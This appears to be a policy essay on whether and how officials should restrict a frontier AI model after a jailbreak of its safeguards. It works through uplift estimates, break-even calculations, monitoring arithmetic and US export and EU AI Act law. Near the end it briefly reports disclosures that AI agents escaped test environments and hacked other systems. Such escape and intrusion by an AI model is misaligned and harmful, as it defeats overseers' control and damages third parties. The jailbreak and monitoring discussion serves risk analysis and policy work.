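Officials told Anthropic in June to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and David Sacks argued that the problem was serious but easy to solve. As a general rule, this would require a developer that has promoted a model as dangerous to fix any bypass of its safeguards or take the model down.

When someone gets past Fable 5's safeguards, it seems fair to ask Anthropic to show that the model is still safe, instead of asking officials to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic had given officials some grounds for this. When it held back Mythos Preview in April, it said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. The public got Fable 5 only because of those safeguards. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* also cites a 2023 warning from Anthropic's chief executive,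 Dario Amodei, that a jailbreak "could be life or death".

According to Gadget Review, officials say they can't staff a permanent search for jailbreaks in every commercial AI product, so they expect developers to find, patch and report them. A strict rule would give developers a strong reason to do this, and officials could apply it within hours, without waiting for anyone to measure uplift.

Because the rule covers "any" jailbreak, a developer could comply by blocking less. If Anthropic had let Fable 5 search source code for flaws from the start, Amazon's researchers would have had little to bypass, and attackers could have got the same help just by asking. The rule would penalise Anthropic for the large safety margin that made Fable 5 more cautious than its rivals, and reward companies that say nothing about the dangers of their models. Amodei's remark was about what a jailbreak might do,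 so it doesn't imply that every jailbreak is an emergency.

The rule is much easier to defend if it covers only bypasses that reach the abilities the safeguards were built to contain. But officials would then have to find out what each bypass reached, so they would lose most of the speed that made the strict rule attractive.

### Waiting for proof of uplift

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic argued that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt their new releases.

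Anthropic believed that its safeguards and monitoring together reduced the risk to about that of models already on the market, though it hadn't promised that the safeguards were perfect. It also accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. On this view, a recall requires evidence that the jailbreak gives attackers something they didn't already have.

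One attraction of this standard is that it would treat companies alike, whereas GPT-5.5 stayed on sale despite a universal jailbreak.

However, evidence of uplift takes time to gather, and attackers may extend a narrow jailbreak within days, as AISI did. The developer also holds much of the evidence, including its logs and the unrestricted model, and loses money if that evidence supports a recall. If officials could act only on demonstrated uplift, a company that tested slowly could keep selling a dangerous product.

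Officials could reasonably impose a short restriction while they investigate whether the jailbreak provides uplift, but demand proof of uplift before imposing a long one.

### What defenders lose

On 14 June, security specialists led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, published an open letter asking the commerce secretary and the national cyber director to lift the controls. SC Media counted over 100 signatures in mid-June. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* put the number at more than 120 and reports that the letter also asked for a new process for assessing AI risk.

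The signatories mainly argued that a restriction takes tools from people who obey it but leaves attackers with other tools. Moussouris wrote at Luta Security that losing Fable 5 inconvenienced Chinese model developers but didn't slow them down, because they carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models. She gives no evidence for this, but it is plausible because switching models is easy.

Moussouris also points to earlier export controls. In the 1990s the US classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies shipped browsers with weak encryption that attackers could break. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list, in wording so broad that it also covered disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to break-ins. Moussouris wrote at Luta Security that she spent years on the US team that renegotiated the wording and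 won exemptions for defenders.

The June order continued to harm defenders after the government lifted it. They still face extra false alarms, and Luta Security says most of the organisations in greatest need of help will never qualify for Mythos. Moussouris adds that other US developers now feel pressure to make their own safeguards oversensitive to avoid being singled out.

The obvious reply is that if GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 are good enough substitutes for attackers, defenders can use them too and lose little without Fable 5. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, so few security teams can have come to depend on it, and the order did not restrict Opus 4.8.

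This reply has some merit, but attackers and defenders aren't in quite the same position. A company may need weeks to approve a new AI supplier, while a criminal can start using one within minutes through a stolen account. An attacker also needs only one usable flaw, whereas a defender has to find and repair nearly all of them, so a slightly weaker model may hurt the defender more.

The signatories' case was strongest for Mythos 5, because only vetted defenders had it and they had no close substitute. Taking it away from them did little to stop a jailbreak of Fable 5.

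### Judging the model without its safeguards

Another view is that if every safeguard will eventually fail, a government should decide before release whether the public can safely have the model without safeguards, rather than wait for a jailbreak.

Anterola and colleagues make perhaps the best published case for something close to this. They propose that any model able to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network at least some of the time should trigger stronger protections, however well it refuses requests. They estimate how much harm such a model would add in a year under different kinds of access. For each estimate, they multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success, and compare the result with a world without AI.

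| Access to a model like Mythos Preview | Estimated extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

A developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the unprotected level to bring the harm from public access below $1 billion a year. The researchers conclude that, as of June 2026, only internal use clearly met this target for the most advanced models, though vetted access might meet it if independent audits confirmed that the controls worked.

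This approach would have avoided much of the trouble in June. Officials would have decided before anyone relied on Fable 5, and a rumour about one prompt wouldn't have started a crisis. Anthropic took a similar approach in April, when it kept Mythos Preview from the public.

The dollar figures are much less well supported than the general idea, and the researchers warn against using them for release decisions. Almost $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, scams and simple malware, which their model would attribute even to an AI that never completed AISI's simulated attack. Only about $18 billion depends on the ability that is supposed to trigger the stronger protections. The estimates also leave out any benefit to defenders. Taken literally, they would rule out public access to GPT-5.5 and many older models.

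The $39.3 billion for filtered access is also based on filters removing only about 40% to 55% of attackers' access. Fable 5's combined protections may remove much more. The researchers' model estimates the remaining access by multiplying four factors and adding leakage, such as stolen accounts. Suppose 20% of attackers can get an account, a jailbreak retains half of Fable 5's ability, usage limits halve the number of attacks, and monitoring misses 20% of them. The remaining access is then 1% (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2) before leakage, which can add up to 0.5% without the total exceeding the target. Nobody has measured these factors for Fable 5, so the example shows only that imperfect protections can be strong in combination.

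Safeguards also only need to hold until attackers can get the same ability elsewhere, and open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind on hacking. A safeguard that fails after a year may have lasted long enough if defenders used the time to repair their software. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier agrees that no safeguard is foolproof, but argues that a ban on one model can only delay a general rise in ability, and that the delay helps only if people use it.

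Developers could avoid relying on safeguards by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, because a jailbreak can't unlock knowledge that a model never had. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calls this approach shaping a model's capabilities, as opposed to gating them. In cybersecurity, however, defenders need much of the same knowledge to find and repair flaws.

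### The break-even point

These positions partly disagree about facts and partly about how to weigh them. A simple calculation helps to separate the two. A restriction is worth imposing if:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that the jailbreak gives attackers serious uplift, L is the loss it would then cause, r is the share of that loss the restriction would prevent, and C is the cost of the restriction, including what defenders lose. L and C must cover the same period.

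Suppose officials are considering a 120-day restriction that would cost $200 million. If the jailbreak gives attackers serious uplift, it would cause $4 billion of losses in that time, and the restriction would prevent a quarter of them, or $1 billion. The restriction then breaks even when p, the probability of serious uplift, is 20%, because 20% of $1 billion is $200 million. If attackers could easily switch to other models, and the restriction therefore prevented only 5% of the losses, p would have to be 100% for it to break even.

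| Invented case | L | r | C | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | $4 billion | 0.25 | $200 million | 20% |
| Attackers switch easily | $4 billion | 0.05 | $200 million | 100% |
| Vetted defenders keep access | $4 billion | 0.25 | $110 million | 11% |
| Losses are a fifth as large | $0.8 billion | 0.25 | $200 million | 100% |
| Losses are twice as large | $8 billion | 0.25 | $200 million | 10% |

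Sacks and Anthropic disagree mostly about p. Moussouris and the other signatories think r is close to zero and C is large. Someone who agreed with them about r could accept that the jailbreak was extremely dangerous and still oppose the order. Letting vetted defenders keep the model lowers C, which makes it easier to justify restricting everyone else.

Officials first have to define serious uplift, because their estimate of its probability depends on the definition. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) collects some numerical definitions from AI companies. The coding company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks. An early OpenAI framework used a doubling of productivity on key hacking tasks, though OpenAI later dropped this definition. The same jailbreak might have a 50% chance of meeting OpenAI's old definition but a 5% chance of meeting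 Magic's.

Officials also have to avoid counting alternative models twice. If L includes only losses beyond what attackers could cause with other models, it already accounts for those models, so officials shouldn't also lower r because of them. They can still lower r to account for attackers who evade the restriction or who will get an equally good model before it ends.

An L of $4 billion isn't absurd, at least for a jailbreak that gave the public the full capabilities of a model like Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to such a model causes $12 billion a year more harm than public access to GPT-5.5, or about $4 billion over 120 days. For a narrow jailbreak, L would be much lower.

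But that $12 billion depends heavily on a few test runs. It is based on Mythos Preview completing AISI's simulated attack six times in ten and GPT-5.5 completing it two times in ten, and each additional success in ten adds $3 billion a year. It also scales with total losses from cybercrime, which the researchers put at $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that interval, L would run from $0.8 billion to $8 billion, and the break-even p from 100% to 10%. Officials can use the formula to see which of their assumptions would change the decision, though it won't give them a precise answer.

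### Rare disasters and weak evidence

Average losses can depend mostly on events that will probably never happen. Suppose a jailbreak with serious uplift leads to $2 billion of losses 99% of the time and a $200 billion disaster 1% of the time. The average loss is just under $4 billion, and half of that comes from the disaster. Officials who planned for the most likely loss of $2 billion would set the break-even p at 40% instead of 20%. If the chance of disaster were 2%, which nobody can reliably distinguish from 1% here, the average loss would be about $6 billion and the break-even p about 13%.

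Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) encountered both problems in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. Nine security experts then estimated how AI would change these numbers for ransomware attacks on smaller companies. A few very high estimates pulled the experts' average above the middle half of the results. The experts also disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chance of success.

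Language models playing the part of experts gave much lower estimates than human experts did for the same attack, sometimes less than a tenth as high. The researchers used such simulated experts for the other eight kinds of attack, where they had no human estimates for comparison. They found that AI available in late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine cases, but advised against using their exact numbers for decisions.

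A possible disaster doesn't automatically justify a restriction, because the restriction might not prevent it. The attackers most able to cause $200 billion of damage are probably also the most able to hide their identity or use another model. If a restriction prevented 25% of ordinary losses but only 5% of the losses from a disaster, the break-even p in the example would rise from 20% to about 34%. Officials can legitimately give a disaster more weight than its average cost implies, especially if people could die, but they should say so openly instead of inflating p.

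Weak evidence is a reason to run more tests and doesn't favour either side. Suppose officials put p at 20%, the break-even point. They could have researchers try the jailbreak on a range of prohibited tasks. The jailbreak has an 80% chance of succeeding on several of them if the uplift is serious, and a 10% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, success would raise p to 67% and failure would lower it to 5%, so either result would settle whether to restrict the model. Such testing takes days and costs far less than $200 million. Officials would need a very good reason to impose a long restriction without testing first.

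### What a short pause changes

Officials might instead restrict the model for a few days while the testing is done. A short pause costs much less but also prevents less harm, so it doesn't necessarily require much less evidence. If losses and costs both build up evenly, a six-day pause costs $10 million and could prevent $50 million of losses, so it still breaks even at a 20% chance of preventing them.

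A pause has an advantage if attackers rush to use a new jailbreak before the developer fixes it. Suppose a fifth of the $4 billion of losses would fall in the first six days. The pause could then prevent $200 million of losses, and it would break even with p at 5%. If p is 10%, officials should pause the model for six days but shouldn't restrict it for 120.

However, any sudden ban also does damage that doesn't depend on how long it lasts. Recorded Future, a security company, advises businesses to treat frontier models as volatile assets and avoid depending on a single one for critical work. RUSI argues that allied countries learned from the June order that they could lose a frontier model overnight, which may push them towards building their own models or using Chinese open-weight ones. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, companies in a country that is cut off lose both a defence against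 attacks and some of their productivity. If such damage came to $50 million, the six-day pause would cost $60 million in total and break even at 30%.

A voluntary pause probably does less of this damage, since customers are used to outages and staged releases. Recorded Future reports that OpenAI initially limited a later model at the White House's request. But companies may not regard such pauses as voluntary if they expect an order whenever they refuse a request.

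A pause of a few days starting on 12 June would have been fairly easy to defend, because officials couldn't yet know how far the technique reached. The case for continuing it was much weaker by the following week, when Moussouris had described the report publicly and officials still hadn't published evidence of anything worse.

### When to lift a restriction

A restriction should end when it no longer prevents more harm than it causes, which can happen before anyone has fixed the jailbreak. Tests may show that the uplift was small, which lowers p. Software makers may repair the flaws that attackers would have used, which lowers L. A comparable open-weight model may come out, which lowers r. Defenders may also fall further behind on repairs, which raises C.

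The third of these began to happen within days of the June order, when GLM-5.2 came out. From then on, the order was worth keeping only if the technique gave access to Mythos 5's rarer abilities, so officials needed to test whether it did.

According to The Executive Brief's *White House tells Anthropic to block jailbreaks for Fable 5 release*, officials told WIRED that Anthropic would have to make its safeguards impossible to bypass. That standard is far stricter than the calculation requires. Suppose p was 30% when officials imposed the restriction, so the restriction was expected to prevent $300 million of losses at a cost of $200 million. If a repair cut p to 3%, another 120 days of restriction would be expected to prevent only $30 million of losses. Keeping the model offline until p reached zero would cost defenders and other users far more than it saved.

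Officials can't judge a repair by its block rate alone, since even a 99% rate leaves a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through. Monitoring and account bans can stop an attacker long before the hundredth attempt. If each blocked attempt has a 5% chance of leading the developer to close the account, an attacker has only about a 17% chance of getting through before losing it (0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05)). If the chance of closure is 20%, the attacker's chance falls to about 5%.

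Bans help much less if attackers can easily open new accounts. With ten accounts, the 17% chance becomes 84%, so even light identity or payment checks can make monitoring much more effective. Automatic bans also hurt honest users. Under the 5% rule, a programmer who set off ten false alarms while debugging would have a 40% chance of losing her account. A person should therefore review suspicious conversations before the developer closes an account.

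Real attempts aren't independent either. One attacker may find wording that works and be able to reuse it for every task, while another may try a hopeless approach 10,000 times. A reviewer should therefore ask for results for each technique as well as the overall rate, and test variations that the developer didn't use in training. They should also measure how often the repaired classifier blocks ordinary work, because it will keep doing so after the restriction ends.

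Officials should write down the conditions for ending a restriction on the day they impose it. Public accounts of the June order mention neither an end date nor a test that Anthropic had to pass, and officials told reporters different things about what would be enough to lift it. When the commerce secretary allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, his letter cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments. Both may be worthwhile, but neither shows that the jailbreak had become less dangerous.

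A better order would expire after a set period, perhaps a week, unless officials showed that the jailbreak still gave attackers serious help. It would name the tasks on which the repaired model had to resist jailbreaks and the testers who would check it, and would exempt vetted defenders from the start. If the evidence was still uncertain at the end of that period, officials could move to a lighter response, such as blocking the affected category of use, and restore access for everyone else.

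## What the law requires to be shown

US export law didn't require the June order to have an expiry date, a test that Anthropic could pass, or a published account of the danger. Other routes to restricting a model involve different findings and reviewers, and two of them give the government no power to impose restrictions.

| Route | Finding needed | Who makes it | Must they publish it? | Who can review it? |
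|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | An unacceptable risk involving certain countries' military intelligence, or a technology essential to national security | Commerce Department | No | Courts, mainly on whether Commerce exceeded its powers |
| Executive order of 2 June | Cyber abilities above a classified threshold | Director of the National Security Agency | No | Nobody, under the order itself |
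| White House accord | None by the government | An outside auditor, who reports to the company's board | No | The board |
| EU AI Act | That a restriction is necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Not in full, because of trade secrets | EU courts |
| Bills in Congress | That a model is dangerous | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Depends on the final text | US courts, unless Congress exempts the regulator |

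### The two provisions behind the June letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export rules, can use an "is informed" letter to notify a company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The June letter covered every foreign national, and HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was to stay in force until BIS sent another one.

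Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited two provisions. One is *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran, or be put to a "military-intelligence end use". That term means developing, operating or maintaining listed military items to support those services. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial, so a worldwide licence requirement comes close to a worldwide ban.

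The rule doesn't cover criminals, and a neighbouring section deals with civilian intelligence agencies. Even proof that a jailbroken Fable 5 could help a ransomware gang rob banks would therefore not support the required finding, though modest evidence that Chinese military intelligence was using the model might.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick didn't explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. This may matter less than it seems, because BIS can rely on the danger posed by a user without identifying a dangerous use. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give a finding about foreign military intelligence some factual basis. But it found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign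 person, whatever their country. Commerce could reply that a Chinese officer can pose as a Canadian customer, but the officer could also pose as an American customer, to whom a restriction on foreign persons wouldn't apply.

The other provision, the U.S. Code's *§ 4817*, concerns technologies. It requires the president to lead several agencies in identifying emerging technologies essential to national security. The agencies must invite public comment and consider what other countries have developed, whether controls would slow the technology's spread, and how controls would affect American developers. Commerce then controls the technologies they identify, and may use interim controls such as a private letter.

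In June, those questions would have led officials to China's Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic says matched Fable 5 on Amazon's tasks. But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He was comparing such letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review. His answer doesn't settle whether anyone had identified Fable 5 through the separate process in § 4817. The text applies interim controls to technology "identified pursuant to" that process, which suggests that identification comes first, though Commerce could argue that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for public comment.

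Four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick about this on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they also asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether other public models had the same ability. Kessler later testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He pointed to CAISI for the technical assessment.

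The closest thing to a public finding came in the letter of 26 June that restored Mythos 5 to some organisations. In it, Commerce said it had evaluated "diversion risks" and Lutnick judged the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Diversion is the right legal question under § 744.22, but these statements don't show what the risks had been or what had reduced them.

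A single jailbreak demonstration could be enough in practice, because the rule sets no minimum evidence for an "unacceptable" risk and Commerce can keep its reasons private. The demonstration can show that a hostile service with an account could get more out of the model than Anthropic intended. To make the finding, Commerce must also judge how likely such a service is to get an account and use it.

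Under § 744.22, Commerce can restrict a model for having a dangerous ability, even if rival models have it too. The factors in § 4817 instead favour a test of marginal risk. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the § 744.22 approach is much easier to administer because officials don't have to track every rival model. He adds that CAISI already tests frontier models, but that the government has published no standard for which results lead to which restrictions.

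### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both provisions apply only to exports and similar transfers. A person who uses Fable 5, even from abroad, sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never receives the model.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the government's authority "plausible" on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. He considered whether Commerce might be controlling the model's weights, its outputs or access to it.

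The weights, the numbers that make up the model, fit the export rules best. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees who work with them directly. Some of those employees might be needed to repair the safeguards.

The model's outputs are a more promising target. The export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some of a model's answers, such as help with equipment or software for cyberattacks. A jailbreak would matter most in law under this reading. If the classifiers reliably blocked such answers, Commerce would have little reason to restrict everything else the model does, but if a jailbreak produced them, Commerce could argue that only a broader ban would keep them from foreign users.

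The jailbreak would have to produce information connected to a controlled item, and a repair to ordinary code probably isn't such information. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce didn't identify any controlled item in its letter. The Harvard essay adds that the letter restricted the models and didn't mention individual outputs.

Access is the hardest of the three to justify. *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as sending an item out of the country, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, a release means letting the person inspect something that reveals the technology or source code, or exchanging it with them in speech or writing. Fable 5's users see neither its weights nor its code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that using cloud software remotely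 isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring such use under export control, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had the power.

Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay doubts that the possibility of distillation makes access a release, because BIS has said that theoretical or potential access doesn't count. The rules on releases inside the US also exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. A jailbreak would strengthen the distillation argument only if it let someone collect forbidden answers on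 a large scale.

For the order as Lutnick wrote it, the doubts seem stronger than the case in favor. Rozenshtein's reading is most persuasive when applied to dangerous outputs, and he too thought it "far from clear" that remote use was an export.

Sanctions law is another possible basis, since the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. The Harvard essay argues that this basis is even weaker, partly because Congress has barred the use of sanctions to control "informational materials". Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in a temporary category for emerging items, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. That wouldn't settle whether access is an export, but companies would know in advance which abilities worried the government.

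### What a court could examine

No court has ruled on the June letter. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. Legion argued that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the court to set the directive aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime, but the government lifted the controls a week after the suit began. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims.

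Even if the case had continued, the judge might never have examined the jailbreak. Courts normally review federal agencies' decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets them overturn a decision that is arbitrary or lacks evidence. Another section of the U.S. Code, § 4821, exempts export controls from that review and from the usual duty to consult the public on new rules. An earlier export law had a similar exemption, and ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, described licensing decisions under that law as "final and unreviewable".

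Courts can generally still hear claims that an agency exceeded its legal powers or violated the constitution. A judge could therefore have decided whether access to Fable 5 is an export, but probably not whether Amazon's finding was serious enough to justify the order.

Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. The Harvard essay treats the protection for such materials as a limit on sanctions but not on the export regulations. But § 4817 bars Commerce from using it to control technology covered by the same protection. If a court agreed with Legion, Commerce could lose § 4817 as a ground and would have to rely on its other ground, § 744.22.

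The Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk got closer scrutiny because it rested on different laws. The government had to submit its record, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California called "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company can still lose under this kind of review. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation of Anthropic under another law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

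### The executive order and the accord

Ten days before the June letter, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

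A jailbreak demonstration wouldn't make a model "covered", because that designation depends on the model's capabilities, not on how well its safeguards work. The designation also doesn't restrict anything, but early access would let government testers look for jailbreaks and ask for fixes before customers depend on the model.

The order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of new models. It also leaves agencies' existing powers unchanged, so Commerce didn't violate it by imposing a licence requirement on Anthropic. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's process. A developer might reasonably conclude that taking part is less voluntary than it sounds. In September, a coalition was still asking the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models (Americans for Responsible Innovation,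 *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The White House accord of 29 September covers safeguards more directly. OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, agreeing to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor or single way of testing. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by the end of January.

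Under the accord, one good jailbreak demonstration could be enough for an auditor to report that a safeguard doesn't work. The board committee would then have to make sure the company fixed it. The accord isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, so the government couldn't use it to withdraw the model.

### The European Union

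Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 of the Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model when it can't tell from the developer's documents whether the developer is complying, or when it is investigating a "systemic risk". A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by raising an alert. Under Article 93, the Commission can request safety measures if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". The article doesn't repeat that test for the more severe step of restricting or withdrawing a model, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate".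 But EU law also requires such measures to be proportionate, and a developer can challenge them in court, so the Commission would struggle to defend withdrawing a model on less evidence than it needs to request safety measures.

A single jailbreak could therefore lead to an evaluation, but would rarely justify a withdrawal by itself. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, so a jailbreak that yields only what weaker models already provide would be poor evidence of that risk. Except in emergencies, developers also normally get at least ten working days to respond before a decision, whereas Anthropic says it got 90 minutes in June.

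The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. The investigations would follow the companies' disclosures that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

### The three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI news publication Transformer, compares three proposals before Congress on 4 December, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. A court could review whether the evidence supported a decision to block a model, unless Congress exempted the new regulator from such review, as it did with export controls. If a court reviewed a decision that relied on a jailbreak demonstration,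 officials would have to defend the demonstration.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a successful jailbreak wouldn't automatically put a developer in breach of one. To restrict the model, the regulator would have to conclude that it was dangerous, and a single demonstration would support that conclusion only if the jailbreak gave attackers serious help.

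A jailbreak would carry more weight under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Officials can ask a developer to resolve a doubt before they approve a model, but they usually have to justify withdrawing one that people already use. One unexplained bypass might reasonably delay approval, but it shouldn't be enough to refuse it permanently.

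The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would be well placed to compare a jailbroken model with the unrestricted version, which outsiders usually can't do, so they could test a single jailbreak report properly before anyone acted on it. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, though a court might not consider an attack unintended if a jailbreaker deliberately ordered it. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.
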